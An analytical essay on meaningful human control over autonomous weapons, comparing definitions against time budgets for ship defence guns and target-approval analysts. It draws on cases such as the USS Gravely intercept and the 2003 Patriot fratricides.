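# Human control, transparency and fail-safe mechanisms for military AI, and how far they work under time pressure

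## How do weapons act on their own, and how much time does that leave people?

Armed forces use software to find, identify and track targets, to recommend attacks to commanders and, in some weapons, to fire without waiting for a person. This software works faster than people can follow, and its errors can kill. Governments, engineers and campaigners have proposed several safeguards: human control over the use of force, limits that a commander sets in advance, mechanisms that stop a weapon, openness about how a system works, national rules and international agreements. Most of these safeguards take time to operate, and the time available ranges from thousandths of a second to days.

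The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can fire by itself and is a ship's last defence against missiles. At about 11.30 pm on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without damage or injuries, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. A defence official quoted in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) confirmed that Phalanx had shot the missile down, but declined to say why the ship's longer-range missiles had not done so earlier.

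Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, quotes a former navy captain who put the missile's speed at about 600 mph, the gun's burst at two to three seconds, and the kill at about four seconds before impact. At that speed (268 m/s), the missile would cover a mile in six seconds, so the four-second estimate would put it about 1.1 km from the ship when it was destroyed. The longer-range interceptors work at 8 miles or more, a distance the missile would have taken about 48 seconds or more to cover.

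Software can carry out every step from detection to firing. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the Phalanx gun, says that the system searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and then assesses whether it has killed the target. A radar on the gun mount sweeps the sky, and a computer works out which contacts threaten the ship. A second radar follows the chosen contact while the gun fires 75 rounds a second. A burst of two to three seconds uses 150 to 225 of the 1,550 rounds in the magazine.

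The crew choose the gun's mode beforehand. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer fires, and an operator can override it to break off the engagement. Lendon does not report which mode Gravely's crew had chosen. If it was automatic, an operator who first noticed the missile at one mile had six seconds to decide whether to override the computer, which would have helped only if the target had been something else.

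### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Phalanx fits this definition when it is in automatic mode. Enemark told a British parliamentary committee in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that the US government has used nearly the same definition since 2012 and that the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar one in 2021. Britain has used a much narrower definition, and states still disagree about which is right.

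The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and fires. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of these weapons, counts purely mechanical ones too. Wood also warns readers not to infer agency from words like "decide", which are shorthand for the machine executing a process.

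A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, and a person approves or rejects them. It may recommend a shot at one incoming missile, or turn weeks of imagery and intercepted signals into a list of buildings to bomb. The person's formal role is the same in both cases, but they have much less time to decide in the first.

People in the field describe that role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. They apply it to each engagement, meaning a single use of force against a target:

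- **In the loop:** a person must approve each engagement.
- **On the loop:** the system engages by itself, and a person can veto it.
- **Out of the loop:** a person can do neither once the weapon is active. Wood calls this "off the loop".

The same weapon can move between these positions. Phalanx puts the operator in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode with an override. If the engagement ends before the operator can understand it, the operator is effectively out of the loop. These labels alone don't establish whether an arrangement meets the proposed standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and have real influence over each use of force.

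People can also end up out of the loop for reasons other than speed. Enemark describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. It needs no communication link to an operator, and its flight stays within a preset time and area. A radar station doesn't require a response within seconds, but the designers built a weapon that can finish its attack without human approval. Enemark worries that it has no apparent way to break off the attack if people approach the radar in the meantime.

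International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever the person's position. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty requires more checking from a staff with a day than from a crew with twenty seconds.

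Enemark argues that software alone cannot satisfy the first two principles, understood as moral requirements. A sensor may detect a rifle-shaped object, but distinction also depends on who is carrying it and why. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military objectives, which share no unit of measurement. The argument is strongest in a crowded street and much weaker over open water, where an object flying at a ship at several hundred metres a second, a few metres above the waves, is very unlikely to be anything but a missile. Threats are harder to identify near a coast, because airliners and friendly aircraft use the same airspace.

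### How much time there is

The time budget is the time between detecting a threat or target and the last moment when acting still helps. For an incoming weapon, the weapon's distance and speed set the upper limit on this time.

A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 m away arrives in 0.4 seconds if it averages 250 m/s. A person who is waiting for a signal and only has to press a button needs about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to react, which leaves 0.15 to 0.2 seconds for whatever the button triggers. That reaction time includes no judgement, because the person already knows what will appear and what to do about it. A crew member inside the vehicle who is looking the other way could not react in time.

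At sea the curve of the Earth decides when the clock starts. From a height h, a straight line of sight touches the surface at a distance d, and Pythagoras gives d² = (R + h)² − R², which is very nearly 2Rh when h is tiny compared with the Earth's radius R. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward, so engineers stretch R by a factor of 4/3. RF Essentials, a reference site for radio engineers, adds one such distance for the antenna and another for the target. With R = 6,371 km and heights in metres, the sum comes to:

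Radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar antenna 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). A missile travelling at 300 m/s, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 850 m/s covers it in about 32 seconds.

The faster figure is realistic. RANE's *United States* (2008), an assessment of the supersonic missile threat to the US fleet, describes a Russian-designed missile, the "Sizzler", whose last stage flies about 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. That is roughly 800 to 900 m/s, depending on whether the miles are statute or nautical.

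A taller mast adds little warning time, because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height to 40 m extends the horizon by less than 8 km, which adds 25 seconds against the slow missile and 9 against the fast one.

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes the design of the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which links the radars and weapons on US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Allowing for imperfect radar propagation as well as geometry, the paper takes 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) as a plausible radar horizon for a sea-skimming missile. At half a nautical mile per second, the missile covers that distance in 20 seconds, an even shorter time than the previous estimate. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, and the paper concludes that a process with a person in the loop "cannot be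 used in this case".

The table sets these cases beside some slower and faster ones. Its first row and last two rows give orders of magnitude.

| Situation | What sets the clock | Time budget | What a person can do within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber defence | Hostile traffic reaches a network | Milliseconds | Nothing; people write the rules beforehand |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m at 250 m/s | 0.4 s | A reflex at most |
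| Gravely's missile, from one mile | 1.6 km at 268 m/s | 6 s | Override the gun, if already watching |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, designers' case | 18.5 km at 926 m/s | 20 s | Attempt a veto; a manual decision leaves 5 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, full radar horizon | 28 km at 850 m/s | 32 s | Veto; approve only if detection is almost instant |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer, full radar horizon | 28 km at 300 m/s | 92 s | Approve, if detection goes quickly |
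| Warning of a long-range ballistic missile | A flight of up to about half an hour | Minutes | Compare sensors, confer, decide |
| Planned strike on a fixed target | The commander's schedule | Hours or days | Verify the target, estimate civilian harm, take legal advice |

Two of these rows cover cases that vary a good deal. Ballistic missiles leave minutes only when they come from far away. The commander of USS Carney, another destroyer in the Red Sea campaign, said the crew had only seconds to respond to the ballistic missiles that the Houthis fired at ships, according to Task & Purpose.

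In cyber defence, a filter blocks hostile traffic in milliseconds, while people take hours or weeks to repair the underlying flaw. The time they have to do so before attackers exploit the flaw is shrinking. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed exploitation. That average fell to a month in 2025, and in 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day.

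### Where the seconds go

All of these time budgets start when the threat could first be detected. A person gets involved after the sensors and software have used some of that time, and occasionally most of it.

Detection comes first. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes the radars on a carrier. One long-range search radar rotates every 5 seconds, another revisits a target every 4 seconds, and a third, which watches the sea surface, does so every 2 seconds. A single echo is weak evidence of a target, because waves, birds and rain also produce echoes. Many surveillance systems therefore declare a track (a moving object with a known course) only after four contacts in seven looks. With a look every 5 seconds, the fourth contact comes 15 to 30 seconds after the first.

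That delay leaves very little time to stop the missile with a 32-second budget. In the good case, the track appears on a screen with 17 seconds remaining, and a manual decision that takes 15 seconds lets the missile come within 2 km of the ship before anyone fires. In the bad case, the operator first learns of the missile 2 seconds before it arrives.

Crowded surroundings make this worse. To extend a track, the software looks for the next contact inside a small window where the target should be. If the window has area A and lies in a region of area G with N stray contacts in each scan, the chance that at least one stray lands in the window is 1 − (1 − A/G)^N. When the window covers 1% of the region, five strays give a 5% chance of a false match, and fifty give about 40%. The software can reduce false tracks by requiring more contacts, but each extra contact takes another turn of the radar.

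The SSDS engineers worked around this by measuring how fast an object is approaching, which two of the radars can do from the Doppler shift of its echo. Random clutter rarely looks like a fast, steady approach, so the system can declare a track after two or three contacts, or after only one if the object is very fast and already close.

Classifying a target takes up more of the available time. Before firing, the system sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its signal has faded for a moment, so Thomas and colleagues describe a design goal of sending at least three challenges "when sufficient time exists", spaced so that one fade cannot block them all. The system also keeps a running score of how likely each track is to be real, and it may not fire automatically until the score passes a threshold. The designers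 wanted the average time between false engagements to exceed the working life of the system. Their diagram of the process ends at a line marking the last moment to order an engagement. By that point, the system has much less evidence about a small, fast target than about a large, slow one.

Communication links can give people more time or less. Ships can share radar data, which sometimes lets one ship track a missile that is still below its own horizon. For an operator on another continent, though, the link only adds delay. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. The picture has to make that trip to reach the operator, and the command has to make it again to reach the weapon. Together the two trips take nearly half a second before any processing or thought, by which time the grenade in the earlier example would already have hit.

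Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, convert such delays into distance. If a defence takes 10 seconds to react, a missile travelling at the speed of sound gets 3.43 km closer, and one travelling at 850 m/s gets 8.5 km closer, almost a third of the distance from the radar horizon.

Lost distance matters because defenders usually need more than one shot. Prengaman and colleagues calculate that if each shot stops a missile with probability P, a ship that fires M shots at each of N missiles stops them all with probability [1 − (1 − P)^M]^N. Suppose each shot works 80% of the time and the ship faces four missiles. With three shots at each missile, it has about a 97% chance of stopping the whole raid. If waiting for a person's approval leaves time for only two shots at each, that chance falls to about 85%, so the chance of a hit rises from about 3% to 15% even if the person approves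 every engagement correctly.

This is the strongest case for letting such weapons fire by themselves, but its own advocates, Prengaman and colleagues, accept that automation brings a chance of a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention". They single out an attack on friendly forces as a very serious case. People can still act earlier, and in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne argued that operators should manage the system through rules they have set beforehand instead of trying to react to each threat as it comes.

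Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, illustrates the idea with a fictional night battle in a crowded gulf. Officers enter the firing rules in the evening. When an aircraft leaves the commercial traffic and launches missiles, the system alerts them, and they have time to evaluate the targets and engage at first in semi-automatic mode. As the missiles close in, the officers go from approving engagements to watching them, and the last kills are fully automatic. The whole fight takes less than five minutes.

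### Pressure from the threat and pressure from the commander

In all the missile cases, the attacker imposes the time pressure. If the crew do nothing before the deadline, the missile hits them.

When a headquarters is planning strikes on buildings, bridges or the homes of enemy fighters, taking another hour to check a target usually means the strike happens an hour later. The time pressure comes from commanders choosing a higher tempo of attack, perhaps for good military reasons, and that tempo determines how long anyone can look at each target. Four reviewers who each work ten hours have 40 hours between them, which gives them two hours per target if there are 20 targets and six minutes if there are 400. Software that proposes targets makes 400 possible because it removes the slow work of finding them, which leaves review as the bottleneck.

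The Cipher Brief article argues that the distinction is weakening. With a person making the decisions, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, and an adversary who removes the person will run it orders of magnitude faster. On this view, competition sets the pace even when there is no incoming missile. The argument is persuasive for networks, where attacker and defender race to find the same flaw and the loser gets hacked, but weaker for strikes. All of the article's figures on speed come from cyber operations, and it offers no comparable evidence that a side loses anything by taking an hour longer over a fixed target. It also acknowledges that reviewers working at the machine's pace can do little more than a sanity check, and that one remedy is to slow the system down or narrow its scope until review becomes possible.

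Many cases fall in between. Ousborne noted the spread of truck-mounted cruise missiles, whose launchers fire and then drive off, leaving the forces hunting them minutes to act. The truck's movement sets that limit, but the consequences of missing it vary. Waiting may lead to deaths if the launcher is about to fire again, but if it is driving back to a depot, the staff lose an opportunity and can look for it again tomorrow.

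Imposed time pressure also depends on earlier choices. A commander who sails close to a hostile shore gives up warning time, as Ousborne pointed out, and a navy that buys better radars regains some. Politics can also reduce the time available. In Whitely's scenario, commanders who want to avoid starting a war impose tight rules on when ships may fire, which shrinks the space in which the ships can defend themselves. These decisions are made hours or years before the missile crosses the horizon, and the crew have to work with the seconds that remain, whereas a headquarters with a list of 400 buildings can still decide to strike 20.

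## What would make human control meaningful?

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 note had described letting a drone attack based on data from its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the software properly assessed distinction and proportionality. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, compared the two statements and called for a firmer promise that there would be "meaningful" human control over individual attacks.

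The group named three conditions. The people who plan an attack and operate the weapon need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In June 2013, a minister told the Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters (*Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, 2013). Article 36 had rejected this answer in April. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without someone setting some parameters, so promising that a person will set them rules nothing out.

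Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats, trace the standard to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the shot.

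Two cases help to test the definitions that followed. In the first, a ship's gun in automatic mode fires at missiles while an operator watches with a hand on the override. For the second, suppose that software proposes a house as the home of an enemy fighter and shows an analyst at a headquarters a map, a photograph and a confidence score. The analyst approves the target after ten seconds. No missile is on its way, and the strike happens hours later.

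By the usual labels, the analyst has more control, because the analyst is in the loop and the gun's operator is only on it. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* for dropping these labels, objecting that they set no minimum quality for the person's involvement. The labels also depend on which process one counts as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front.

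### Conditions on the person and the weapon

Article 36's conditions mostly concern people. Roff and Moyes add requirements for the machine, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. Someone must act in time, timely intervention must be possible afterwards, and people must be accountable for the result. Roff and Moyes let "timely" range from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system to intervene when no person is quick enough.

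The gun does fairly well on this list. Its crew know what its sensors respond to and what else is nearby, and they can switch it on while that knowledge is still current. The difficulty is how long they leave it on. Roff and Moyes argue that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order, because the law requires human judgement about each attack. Four missiles arriving together are plausibly one attack. But if the gun stays in automatic mode for a week-long voyage, the officer who switched it on has not judged the attacks that follow. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart targets can be, in distance or time, and still belong to a single attack, so the cases in between have no clear answer.

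The analyst gives a separate order for each target. But the analyst can't tell from a confidence score why the software picked this house, and ten seconds is not long enough to find out, so the approval doesn't meet the second premise.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If almost every weapon in history fails this standard, we can't use it to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

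They start instead from what armed forces already do. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre count both as being in control, and draw out three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
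- Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre consider defensive guns to be under meaningful human control because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the gun and supervise it while it runs. They count at least 30 countries with systems of this type, and they argue that states would never adopt a definition that ruled out weapons already in uncontroversial use. They are probably right about what states would accept, but this reasoning partly assumes from the start that the guns should qualify.

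In their view, ten seconds could be enough for the analyst, because a person may rely on work that other people have done. A pilot bombing a planned target may have no longer, but depends on lawyers, staff and commanders who studied it beforehand. Similarly, if colleagues spent the morning verifying the house, a ten-second final check might be enough. If software did the earlier work too, nobody has made an informed decision, and the analyst is in the same position as the person in the room with the light bulb.

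### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use the philosophy of free will to ask what sort of control makes a person morally responsible for an action. They borrow an answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible when their action comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise the reason to go out, but still be unable to leave the house because their decision process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that run partly through machines, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control.

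They call the first *tracking*. The behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, must vary with the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. To make this precise they use a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the presence of children is a reason to hold fire. Then two statements have to be true:

- If children were present, the system would register them.
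- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system must then act on the answer as its users' moral reasons require. Both statements also cover situations that haven't come up, so a good record so far doesn't prove them. The paper's example is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow instead. It gave good results at first, but then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf.

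The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, people can exercise control over a weapon from another place and at some time before it fires.

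Whether the gun tracks the crew's reasons depends on where the ship is. The crew want to destroy missiles and spare everything else. Over open water, a gun that selects targets by speed and course will do roughly that. In a crowded gulf, it might fire at a friendly aircraft and so fail to track those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the surroundings can restore tracking, as a city might do by giving driverless cars their own lanes. A navy could keep its aircraft out of the gun's range.

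The analyst's case closely resembles one used to show how tracing fails. In that example, programmers know the system's weaknesses but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the military will make the morally important decisions. Officers accept that responsibility but overrate the system. Each group has only half of the understanding that tracing requires, and adding an analyst who approves targets every ten seconds does not give anyone both halves.

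Proponents of this account accept that, odd as it sounds, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it. The commander is plainly guilty. Control in this sense makes someone responsible for an attack but does not make the attack right.

### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, thought that the debate had left the standard without content. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, wrote in 2019 that the requirement was "little more than an empty box". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, develop their proposal for filling it. They want people to keep three roles: preventing a malfunction from harming civilians, being answerable under criminal law, and making the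 decisions that affect people's lives as moral agents. They doubt that one rule for all weapons can secure these roles, so they adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
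5. Software selects and attacks within a mission that people defined beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that people picked during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the area and time are so narrow that a person effectively chooses the target. Long searches, learned behaviour and swarming all require more control because they make a weapon harder to predict.

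They find some support in the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on the map. An early version worked only this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so the Royal Air Force urgently requested a change that would let a person pick the target with a laser. Some objections to autonomous attack have therefore come from the armed forces themselves.

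The gun sits at level 4 and is the kind of weapon Amoroso and Tamburrini would exempt, but only once states have agreed to the exemption. The analyst works at level 3 but doesn't qualify for it, because no person chose the house during planning. One weakness of the scale is that if the software showed two houses instead of one, the analyst would move up to level 2 without thinking any harder. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this with separate duties on design and training, which matter more for the analyst than the level does. Under these duties, operators must get understandable information and the machine's reasons for a proposal.

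### Judgment instead of control

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, is worded differently and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Defenders of this wording argue that a person often has no control over a weapon after launch, though firing it may have taken a good deal of judgment. They add that the right amount of judgment differs between a dogfight and a planned bombing raid. They also argue that a person can have control without using judgment. The person with the light bulb decides, in a mechanical sense, whether the weapon fires. If the worry is that nobody is thinking, a rule about judgment addresses it more directly than a rule about control.

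People who prefer "control" answer that judgment is too passive. An officer can judge a situation soundly at eight o'clock but have no influence over the weapon when a bus arrives at nine. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, but neither does "meaningful". *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air Force press paper by Cook, favours adopting the standard but calls it useless and potentially harmful without further refinement.

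DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon in effect already applies meaningful human control to targeting, though in a disjointed form, and should say so openly. DiNapoli also identifies a gap in regulation where AI helps with target development, which is the analyst's work.

### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Analyst approving a target in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
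| Article 36 | Doubtful: a person starts the gun but may not start each attack | Fails: too little information |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Fails: no time to deliberate | Fails: no deliberation |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes for one raid, fails over many separate attacks | Fails: a button pressed on a cue |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes only if other people have verified the target |
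| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if only missiles look like missiles there, and someone knows the gun's limits | Fails if nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes once states agree an exception | Fails: level 3 without an exception |
| US "appropriate judgment" | Passes | Unclear: little judgment, but no set minimum |

Most of the disagreement is about the gun, and whether switching it on counts as deciding to attack. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were using the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. An officer who switches on a gun has control over the weapon system but perhaps not over each attack.

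Horowitz and Scharre explain that people disagree about the legal role of meaningful human control. Some see it as a way of making sure that weapons comply with existing law, so they see no further problem with a gun that reliably hits only missiles. Others see it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could obey every existing rule and still be illegal.

The analyst meets the definitions much less well than the gun's crew, despite being the one in the loop. Under most of them, a person who set up a well-understood machine an hour ago would have more meaningful control than one who approves an opaque proposal now. More time would help the analyst, while the gun's crew have to rely on what they did before the missile appeared.

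### Can anyone meet the standard?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz gives three reasons for doubting that people can have this control over AI-enabled weapons at all.

The first is cognitive. People use quick, automatic reasoning for routine matters and slow, deliberate reasoning for hard ones, and they tend to use the quick kind with computers. When they do, they pass over doubts and ignore missing evidence, which encourages automation bias. Experience might correct this, but frequent software updates can leave operators with an outdated understanding of how the system behaves.

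The second reason concerns what people can know. An AI system works from categories in past data and misses anything that is hard to turn into data. Friendship, enmity and social ties are harder to label than chairs or birds. Schwarz compares a machine's recommendation with a commander's order. A subordinate usually knows something of the commander's background and prejudices and can tell when an order deserves a challenge, but the analyst has no similar knowledge of the software.

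Time pressure is another problem. A gun like Phalanx allows people only a few seconds, and Schwarz argues that software which predicts and recommends creates its own urgency, pushing people toward action even when nothing is approaching. Schwarz still thinks the standard is useful in law as a way to keep some human involvement, but objects that people can keep formal legal control while losing the ability to make a moral decision and feel its weight.

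The best reply is that these limits rarely all apply with full force to the same weapon. The gun's crew have very little time, but over open water they face little of the epistemic problem, because there is only one narrow class of target and they have had months to learn how the gun behaves. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right that control need not be close in time to its effects, a fast weapon can still be under control. The analyst has a severe epistemic problem, but headquarters could lift the analyst's time limit whenever it chose. The objection may also be too broad, since it would imply that the pilot firing beyond visual range has no control, which few people would accept.

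This reply works for missiles because no one needs to agonise over destroying one. But when the target is a person, setting up a system carefully in advance is not obviously the same as deciding that this person should die, and Schwarz's worry about losing the weight of that decision remains.

### Who answers for a mistake?

The best-known account of the responsibility problem is *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths a weapon causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks people it should have spared. Its programmers may have warned about its limits, and they could not foresee everything a learning system would do. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. Punishing the machine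 makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly be blamed, using the weapon is wrong, even if it makes few mistakes. Later writers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap.

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the US Patriot air defence system, which mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, early in the Iraq War, and killed their crews.

Tracing is the most promising answer. A commander who releases a weapon without understanding it is to blame for that earlier choice, just as the driver is to blame for starting to drink. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, similarly argues that a conscientious commander uses such weapons only where they can identify targets that are permissible to attack, and is responsible for the damage if they cannot. The commander doesn't need to be certain of the outcome. Johannes Himmelreich,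 another philosopher Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, notes that commanders often control only the probability of an outcome, even when they give orders to people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think this works only where a commander can predict what the weapon will do. On a cluttered battlefield, a commander may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen the error. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers might all escape conviction. Making the state pay compensation would help the victims, but it would not condemn and punish the individuals who commit such crimes, as criminal law is meant to do.

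Their objection is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Sparrow's. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which no one is to blame, as when a properly maintained bomb develops a fault and lands on the wrong street. It would be unacceptable to use a weapon whose mistakes will predictably leave no one to blame, and a commander who knowingly does so can be blamed for that choice. The officer who activates the gun over open water can usually say what it will shoot at, but the analyst who approves the house may be unable to say why it was on the list. In that case, much of the blame for a mistake belongs to whoever decided that ten seconds was enough time to approve a target.

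## Can a supervisor stop a fast weapon before it makes a mistake?

Air defence crews have been able to override their weapons for decades, so their record is the best available evidence of how well a supervisor's veto works. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system of radars and missile launchers, can fire by itself or leave the decision to its crew. In the first two weeks of the Iraq War in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

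### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria were too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just the few Iraq might have had, and a jet coming in to land could meet those criteria.

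The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them. They sent it an electronic challenge, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence.

The challenge was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), the same kind of coded radio check that ships make before firing. A friendly aircraft answers with a device called a transponder. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an enemy missile and a friendly jet with a dead transponder both stay silent. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its pilots. Repeating the challenge, as the designers of the US Navy's ship defences intended, helps only if the transponder works.

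The battery had few other ways to check. Its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been the right decision, but the crew believed the symbol and thought that waiting would let a missile get closer to them.

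On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), interference between Patriot radars was producing false missile tracks. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The crew could have vetoed the launch, but they didn't realise they needed to.

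The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even very accurate software will raise a large share of false alarms. If it recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 13 alarms, and four of them, nearly a third, would be for friendly aircraft.

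A second check could remove most of these errors. If IFF identified 95% of friendly aircraft, and its failures were independent of the software's, a crew using it would have about 0.2 false alarms per campaign instead of four. But the board found that IFF had performed poorly. It also found that Patriot units operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

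John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed both the way the Army had automated the system and the way it trained crews. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor made sure crews understood it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, which taught crews to operate the system quickly but not to recognise when it was wrong.

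### Why supervising is difficult

People are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, in experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to respond whenever it made a double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more double steps than at the start.

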